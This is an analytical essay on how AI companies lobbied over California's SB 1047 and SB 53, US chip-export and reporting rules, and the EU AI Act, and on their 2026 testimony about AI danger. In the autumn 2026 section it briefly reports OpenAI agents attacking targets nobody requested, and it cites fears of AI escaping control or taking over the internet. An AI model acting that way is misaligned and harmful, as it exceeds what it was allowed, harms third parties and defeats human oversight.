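The evidence of industry influence on SB 1047 is strongest for the limits on enforcement and the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic asked for both changes in writing, the legislature made them about three weeks later, and Brookings attributes the enforcement change to the company's request. Wiener described the August amendments as Anthropic's suggestions, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. This shows influence, but proving capture would also require evidence that the changes harmed the public. Brookings thinks the enforcement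 change made the bill significantly less protective, but Anthropic argues that a regulator with no experience building frontier models might have enforced the wrong precautions.

It is harder to say who got the perjury clause removed. GovTech reports that people had used the clause to argue that the bill would put developers in jail, so a false claim may have helped to change the text. But Anthropic had also asked for the deletion without making that claim, arguing that the bill could work without criminal penalties. Wiener also gave up little by agreeing, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

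Academics also had some influence. Researchers at Caltech, for example, argued that nobody could guarantee a model's safety in every possible use. The bill did not ask for a guarantee, but Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped change the bill's wording from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

Industry opposition alone does not explain the veto. Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject the bill, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote in a letter that substantial problems remained after the August amendments. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it. Newsom may also have found the bill's duties too heavy, regardless of their scope. A year later, despite having warned about ignoring smaller models, he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to the largest companies.

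The legislature said it changed SB 53 in response to opponents, and every registered opponent represented business. This is strong evidence that business influenced the bill. But the legislature's statement covers all 13 changes together and doesn't show which of them any opponent had requested.

The working group's influence is a poor explanation for two of the cuts, the audits and the Attorney General's power, because its report favoured independent evaluation and ways to update thresholds quickly. Li was one of the group's three leaders, so its views overlap with the academic objections to SB 1047. The group's support for transparency does, however, explain the general approach of SB 53 at least as well as lobbying does.

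A simple account of industry influence does not explain the higher revenue test either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. Legislators raised the threshold anyway, which helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. The most likely reason is that they wanted to protect start-ups, as the committee had when it proposed the test in July.

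The threat of another veto could explain almost any of the cuts. Governor Newsom had rejected Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had reason to remove whatever might provoke him. Industry could still have influenced the cuts, because companies also wrote to the governor. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* describes a letter in which OpenAI told Newsom that developers should have to follow only federal standards. SB 53 includes a more limited version of that idea, letting a state agency accept equivalent federal rules instead of the state's own. If companies persuaded the governor and legislators then anticipated his objections, the public record would show only the legislators' amendments.

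The aim of matching California's law explains New York's new definition and much of its cut in penalties. A company that operates in both states has a legitimate reason to want one set of definitions, and so does a governor who wants a law that is easy to follow. But if lobbying helped produce California's $500 million test and $1 million penalty, it also indirectly influenced New York's law.

### Forecasts and outcomes

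SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test the forecasts about it directly. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, but it is a much lighter law. Its maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Even if developers stay in California under SB 53, some might have left under SB 1047.

The early evidence doesn't support the forecast of an exodus. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and both have released new models since the law took effect. This is weak evidence of how heavy the duties are, because a company that sells its models in California would gain little by moving its offices.

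When Anthropic supported SB 53, it predicted that the burden would be light because the law would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. That is plausible for companies that already published safety policies and detailed model reports, but it may not hold for a newcomer with no such procedures.

The law can still cause difficulties for a company that already had a safety policy, because the company must now follow what it has published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework, which gives companies a reason to make their frameworks less specific.

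More evidence should come from the first official summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, which are due by 1 January 2027, along with advice on whether to change the definitions. The summaries will be anonymous and combined. SB 53 does not require anyone to report compliance costs, so legislators will have to ask companies for that figure. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

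## Industry submissions on federal rules and the EU AI Act

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 partly because it preferred federal regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the department issued a much broader rule on exports of AI chips. Neither the order nor the rule is in force today. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has lasted longer, despite years of lobbying over the Act.

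### The federal reporting proposal

The 2023 order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could update, and a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September.

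Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations, had acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions on matters such as security against theft and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A cluster counted if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, performing 10^26 operations would take 29 days. The proposal was a process rule of the kind that Casper and colleagues defend, because it did not limit what anyone could build.

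BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that this understated the work, since a report would need input from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customer demand. It asked BIS to require reports only once a year. The Chamber had surveyed its members, who were well placed to estimate the hours, but it gave no figure of its own.

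It also misread the official estimate. It took BIS to mean that each company would spend at most 333 hours a year (5,000 hours divided by 15 companies). But 333 is the lowest average that BIS's figures allow. If the rule covered only five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

Even if BIS had greatly underestimated the work, it might not have mattered much. If the work took ten times as long as BIS expected and 15 companies paid $200 an hour for it, each would spend about $670,000 a year, or 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the chips in a single run of 10^26 operations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI rules, agreed with BIS in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* that the cost was minimal by comparison.

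Annual reports would also have given the government less information. If companies still had to report only their plans for the next six months, a company could plan and finish a training run between two reports. BIS could have prevented this by asking for a full year's plans, although developers may not know them that early. The Chamber's other main request was for confidentiality protections, most of which the proposal already promised.

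The Center for Data Innovation, which wanted the duties to be triggered by performance instead of compute, also said that contributors to open-source projects often work informally and may not know who "owns" a model. This is true of many small projects, but a group of volunteers is unlikely to have $70 million worth of chips. The open-source models most likely to reach 10^26 operations come from large companies that know they own them.

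The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose published list of supporters has included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute (2024) called the proposal "a promising first step". Most of the institute's money came from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. It had no sales to protect, but it is also biased because it campaigns for tighter control of AI.

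BIS never finished the rule, so none of these requests changed it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, two months before BIS published its proposal, so the comments can't have prompted that promise.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its rule on chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before leaving office. It was an "interim final rule", which an agency adopts before taking comments. Companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, the day the comment period closed.

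The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained almost entirely cut off. Each country in the large middle tier had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, although some buyers and governments could get more by agreeing to security conditions. A buyer could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The rule also controlled exports of model weights (the parameters of a trained model), but only for unpublished models above a compute threshold. That threshold came from the 2023 executive order, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

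The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents almost the whole US chip industry by revenue, called for "a significant rethink". Some of its objections, such as that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, needed no inside knowledge. Others drew on the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described. Chips cross several borders during manufacture, and the association explained that the system, combined with another new rule, would count the same computing power against the caps at each crossing. A country with a large packaging industry could therefore use up its cap without keeping any chips. The association also pointed out that a firm replacing a failed chip might have to count the new one too.

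The association's forecast that the caps would push customers towards Chinese suppliers is much harder to check, and its members would lose sales under the caps whether or not the forecast was right. The association also wrote that "more than twenty" NATO allies were in the middle tier, when the number was 19. This small error doesn't affect its argument that the list left out countries the United States had promised to defend.

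Cloud companies objected to limits on where they could put their chips. Glueck (2025), an executive vice president writing for Oracle, explained in *America Last?* that an approved US cloud company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the US, and could put no more than 25% in the middle tier of countries or 7% in any one of them. Dividing 25 by 7, he concluded that the rule "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half".

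The division is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Three and a half countries could receive the maximum share, but a company could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries. Smith found a similar mistake in the bullion merchants' petitions. Glueck's point about the security conditions was more useful. They required data centres abroad to meet a US government standard that, he wrote, requires them to be under US jurisdiction. If he was right, no foreign site could have qualified under the rule as it stood, and a company that runs data centres was more likely to notice this than the officials who wrote the rule.

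Nvidia said that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains an exception for advanced chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Firms that met its conditions could ship these chips without a licence to anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The burden on gaming hardware would therefore have been much lighter than the company suggested. Nvidia had a lot at stake, since it earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States and 17% of its revenue came from China, according to Fortune (2025).

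### Chip makers and AI developers

Anthropic wanted the rule to be stricter in some respects. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended that the government lower the 1,700-chip exemption, because smugglers could place many orders just below it, and spend more on enforcement. The company also proposed a way for middle-tier countries with secure data centres to obtain more chips, so it shared some of the industry's dissatisfaction with the tiers. OpenAI took a position between the two camps. Its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan supported keeping three tiers but letting more countries into the first.

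Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips, so every cap limits its potential sales. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so a rule that kept chips from those developers would hold back its rivals with little direct harm to its own business. Either company could still be right about national security, but neither had expertise in that subject comparable to its knowledge of its own market.

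They also drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's January 2025 release of R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Glueck thought it showed that customers cut off from US technology would have alternatives. Anthropic thought it showed that export controls worked, because DeepSeek had named the shortage of chips as its main constraint. Both inferences are reasonable, because a good Chinese model makes it riskier to turn customers away, and DeepSeek would probably have built a better model with more chips.

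DeepSeek's admission is better evidence than Anthropic's smuggling stories, because DeepSeek had no obvious reason to praise US policy, though it may have had a reason to blame outsiders for its limits. In Anthropic's stories, couriers hid processors in a false pregnancy bump or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia publicly dismissed the stories as "tall tales", and even if they are true, they reveal little about how many chips smugglers move.

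### The rescission and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

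Companies had made all these points, but the administration had already made some of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association opens its comment by quoting a White House warning against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

The promised replacement took 18 months. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft under which it might require foreign governments to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 chips or more. People who knew the draft thought it too seemed "quite burdensome", according to Freifeld (2026). The department withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, but a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

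BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights and its compute threshold. The replacement is narrower but in some places stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if a data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has a US parent company.

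The limit on rented computing is equivalent to about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this is less than half of the old rule's exemption for small orders, although the new limit covers rentals to particular companies and the old one covered exports to a single buyer. BIS's announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government.

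In 2025, the chip makers and Oracle complained that the Biden administration had consulted nobody before it acted. The Trump administration also used an interim final rule, and its rule took effect on the day of publication. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by how people used it. Systems for hiring staff or assessing credit, for example, were "high-risk" and had to meet strict requirements. The proposal included no specific duties for general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to almost any use.

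*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses responses to the Commission's public consultations to compare what different groups wanted. All types of respondent had concerns about AI and supported some form of regulation, but businesses were less worried than other groups and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which is consistent with firms responding to what they stand to lose. A company that supports "some form" of regulation can still oppose each specific duty when legislators propose it.

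In 2022 member states and members of the European Parliament began to discuss adding general-purpose systems to the AI Act. That September, OpenAI sent officials a white paper, which TIME later obtained through a freedom of information request and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have treated systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work, saying that a separate duty to label such output would be enough.

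The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had asked for this, but other large companies had made much the same request, and the principle that risk depends on use was already in the Commission's proposal. Parliament also added new duties for "foundation models", including a duty to assess and reduce risks. ChatGPT had come out two months after OpenAI wrote its paper, and its popularity probably did more than any submission to convince legislators that the models themselves needed rules.

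OpenAI's argument about use had some merit, but adopting it would have left most of the duties with the company's customers. An employer who buys access to a model can check how it ranks job applicants, but can't inspect the data its developer trained it on.

### France, Germany and Italy

By November 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Like OpenAI, they argued that the risk came from how people applied the technology.

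Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, had argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Its advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The German developer Aleph Alpha also opposed the rules. In *Trojan Horses* (2024), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the start-ups' message had also suited the large American companies.

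The governments' position resembled Mistral's, and the company had unusually good access to one of the governments. That makes influence likely, but a government might have wanted to protect a promising national company without prompting. Italy joined the other two although it had no developer of comparable prominence. The finding by Tallberg and colleagues about countries with strong AI sectors fits France and Germany better than Italy, but it concerns what companies and other groups wanted, not how governments reached their decisions.

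The three governments did not get their way, and the deal of December 2023 imposed binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. It also presumed that a model posed "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The deal kept a weaker version of the governments' preferred instrument, because companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

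The Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore appeared to spare every European developer, and some critics suspect that negotiators chose it for that reason. If they did, the protection was brief, because Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was slightly above 10^25 operations. The same day, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as an independent European alternative.

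### The code of practice and the guidelines

Independent experts drafted the code for the EU's AI Office, with nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another group that monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while other participants had less access. Some difference in access is defensible because a developer's engineers know things about testing that a children's charity doesn't, but it is harder to defend if nobody else can see and dispute what the engineers say.

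The list of systemic risks shrank during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the final code, published in July 2025, specified only four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A shorter list means less work for companies, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophes, so the outcome alone can't show which argument persuaded the drafters.

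OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Because signing is voluntary, these decisions are better evidence of what each company would accept than its earlier warnings were.

The Commission also published guidelines that month on which models count as general-purpose. It raised the threshold from the 10^22 operations suggested in its draft to 10^23. The change matters for small developers because training a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which is above the draft threshold but below the final one. The Commission made the change after a consultation, so submissions may have contributed. But Kumar and Manning's forecasts and similar research were also showing that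 low thresholds would soon cover a great many models.

The guidelines could not change the higher threshold of 10^25, because it is written into the Act itself. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### The threshold after the Digital Omnibus

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused within days, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

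The Commission was more accommodating about high-risk systems. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay to the duties for these systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that those duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models.

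### When submissions made a difference

| Request | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce: annual reports to BIS | The whole proposal lapsed | Change of president |
| Chip makers and Oracle: rethink or withdraw the Diffusion Rule | Biden kept it; Trump dropped it | Change of president, perhaps helped by lobbying |
| Anthropic: a stricter limit on small chip orders | Rejected in 2025; some stricter controls in 2026 | Views within the government |
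| OpenAI: general-purpose systems not high-risk by default | Adopted, with separate duties added | Several companies' lobbying and the Act's original design |
| France, Germany and Italy, in line with Mistral: codes of conduct only | Binding duties, with a code as one way to comply | A compromise with Parliament |
| European companies: a two-year pause | Granted in part for high-risk systems, refused for general-purpose models | Late technical standards, a new emphasis on competitiveness, and lobbying |

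The Diffusion Rule comes closest to a controlled comparison. Fortune reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied the Biden administration against it without success. They made much the same case to the Trump administration, which abandoned the rule within four months. Since the arguments had hardly changed, the change of administration probably explains the different outcome. Lobbying may still have affected the timing, or convinced a sympathetic government that amending the rule would not be enough. But the industry would hardly have chosen the replacement it got in November 2026, which suggests that it did not control the policy.

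Companies asked to pause two parts of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models. Their case was stronger for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were running late, and officials could confirm this without relying on the companies. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also late, but the Commission published it a week after the companies' letter, which removed their best reason for delaying those rules.

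## When AI companies ask for regulation or testify to danger

Most of the companies that lobbied over California's bills, the chip rules and the EU AI Act wanted lawmakers to drop, delay or soften something. More rarely, some AI developers have told legislators that their own products could cause a catastrophe and asked for laws to govern them. A witness who profits by playing down a danger deserves suspicion. Admitting to a danger is a reason for more trust only if it is a statement against interest, meaning that the company would be harmed if lawmakers believed it.

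### Altman's two testimonies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known example on 16 May 2023, at the first of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted the government to set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent experts to audit companies against them. He wanted the rules to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

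Altman also told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI. That removed one motive, but as chief executive he still had an interest in the company's success. The following week he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave.

On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, and he asked for one light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. Licensing a developer isn't quite the same as approving each release, but the agency he had proposed in 2023 could have stopped a release by withdrawing the developer's licence.

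He may have changed his mind. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, which made delay look riskier. But neither answer committed OpenAI to anything, and each suited the chairman of the hearing. Richard Blumenthal wanted more regulation in 2023, and Ted Cruz wanted less in 2025.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable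 swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

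On 5 October, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a figure. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press account carried by KSAT.

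The other answers appear in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had spent four years quantifying risks and had published its estimates for certain threats, but the process was complicated. Shane Cahill of Meta did not want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google said there was no rigorous scientific basis for assigning exact probabilities to some catastrophic risks.

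Friend's answer is defensible, because nobody has data on catastrophes that have never happened, but Dwyer's is less so. A precaution that halves the risk is worth 20 times as much if the risk is 20% as it is if the risk is 1%, so a legislator deciding how much a precaution may cost needs at least a rough number. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. His company's witness may have been more cautious than Amodei for scientific reasons, or because a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the answer later.

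Menin also asked the companies to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test, or a test by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. That leaves the decision with OpenAI, which is what Menin had tried to change.

Eight days later the same four companies appeared before a House of Commons committee. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) had listed possible questions in advance, including whether the law should require safety tests before release. Their answers, as given in Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), differed sharply:

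- Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that rules should be mandatory and voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reports.
- Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, said that the company's priority was working on standards.
- Rob Sherman of Meta was glad that Britain was not starting from a blank page, since it already had regulators for particular sectors.

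### Four explanations

A company that asks for regulation may believe what it says, but economists have long had a less flattering explanation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. One of the most valuable things a government can do for established firms is keep out new competitors. He noted that the US airline regulator had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938. Requiring a licence to develop AI could protect established AI companies in the same way.

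Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose a leading AI company sells 10 million subscriptions and a challenger sells 1 million, both at $200 a year, and a new rule costs each company $20 million a year. That is $2 per subscription for the leader and $20 for the challenger. If the challenger raises its price or leaves the market, and the leader can then charge $5 more without losing customers, the leader takes in an extra $50 million a year and is $30 million better off after the cost of the rule.

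Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how firms that profit from a regulation find respectable allies. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. In 2023 Marc Andreessen of a16z applied this to AI and cast some chief executives as the bootleggers. He had a stake too, because his firm invests in start-ups that licensing rules might have burdened. Yandle's account doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol, and an AI company that would profit from regulation may still be right about the danger.

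A third explanation is promotion. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill would put customers off, but the ability that makes an AI model frightening may be the one that makes it worth buying. Booth-Smith told the Commons committee that Anthropic's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). This is a reason to worry about hackers, and also a good advertisement to heads of security departments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, advertising this way to legislators is risky because they can act on the warning.

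Finally, a warning may protect the company from blame. After an accident, a developer that had warned lawmakers could say they had failed to act, and one that had followed a federal standard could cite its compliance.

| Explanation | What the company would probably support | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Duties that cost it money or let others stop its products | It opposes each specific bill |
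| Burden on rivals | Licences and fixed costs that weigh most on small firms, or limits on foreign competitors | It would exempt the challengers it has most reason to fear |
| Promotion | Dramatic talk of future power, with little interest in enforcement | It reveals specific failures or cancels a product |
| Protection from blame | General warnings and a federal standard to point to | It accepts liability or makes precise promises |

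More than one of these can be true of the same company, and even of the same executive.

### What the companies would accept as law

A legislator learns little from a company's general support for regulation, since almost any company can imagine a regulation it would like. The rules likely to cost a developer the most are those that let someone else suspend its product. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month and an outside audit costs $5 million. A 45-day suspension would cost $1.5 billion, as much as 300 audits. A company could sincerely welcome the audits and still fight hard over who can order a suspension.

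In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. The June framework behind the bill covered only companies that develop very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds count against the theory that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups. The requirements could still burden a large rival more than Anthropic if the rival had to build procedures that Anthropic already has.

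The power to stop a model was much narrower. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

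In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin adds that each order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent enough.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Both could be right, because the draft would give one department a power while restricting all the others. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than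 other leading developers had done, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill.

Anthropic had a sincere reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts that the company could reasonably fear giving the administration wide discretion. But he points out that this fear does not explain why the draft would also override state laws on safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court.

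Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Whether its leaked draft of an AI safety bill contradicts that depends on whether the draft is strong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft angered safety advocates and that the company then said it would revise it.

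The FRONTIER Act is another test of how much each company's support for a federal law depends on pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The version introduced in July would also have stopped states from imposing new duties in several areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that want safety rules more than a single rulebook should find the rewrite easier to accept than companies with the opposite priority.

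In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would slow Anthropic, but also its closest rivals while Anthropic was ahead. Amodei did not present the plan as a sacrifice, since he had written in his September essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

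American AI companies could lose their lead if they slowed down and foreign rivals did not. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best closed American models were only about four months ahead of open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. Amodei would reduce this risk by restricting chip sales to China and acting against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those measures would burden Anthropic's rivals whether or not they improved safety.

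OpenAI's best evidence of sincerity is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Duff Gordon told MPs that the company scrapped the release because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. Admitting such specific faults is poor advertising, but outsiders can't tell how much revenue OpenAI gave up, because only the company knows how well the model would have sold.

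OpenAI kept its other promises less fully. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One, Apollo Research, would place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

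Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. A month after Anthropic expressed this concern, critics made a similar complaint about its own bill.

| Company | What it endorsed in autumn 2026 | Where the endorsement stopped |
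|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding rules on tests, outside evaluation and incident reports | Its draft let only a judge stop a model and overrode some state laws |
| OpenAI | Some binding rules, starting with incident reports | Evaluators got less access than Altman had promised |
| Google | A "comprehensive" federal framework | Its witness in London did not endorse a binding one |
| Meta | Britain's existing sector regulators | Its witness in London did not endorse a binding framework either |
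| SpaceXAI | Musk agreed with Amodei's call | It did not attend the New York hearing, despite a subpoena |

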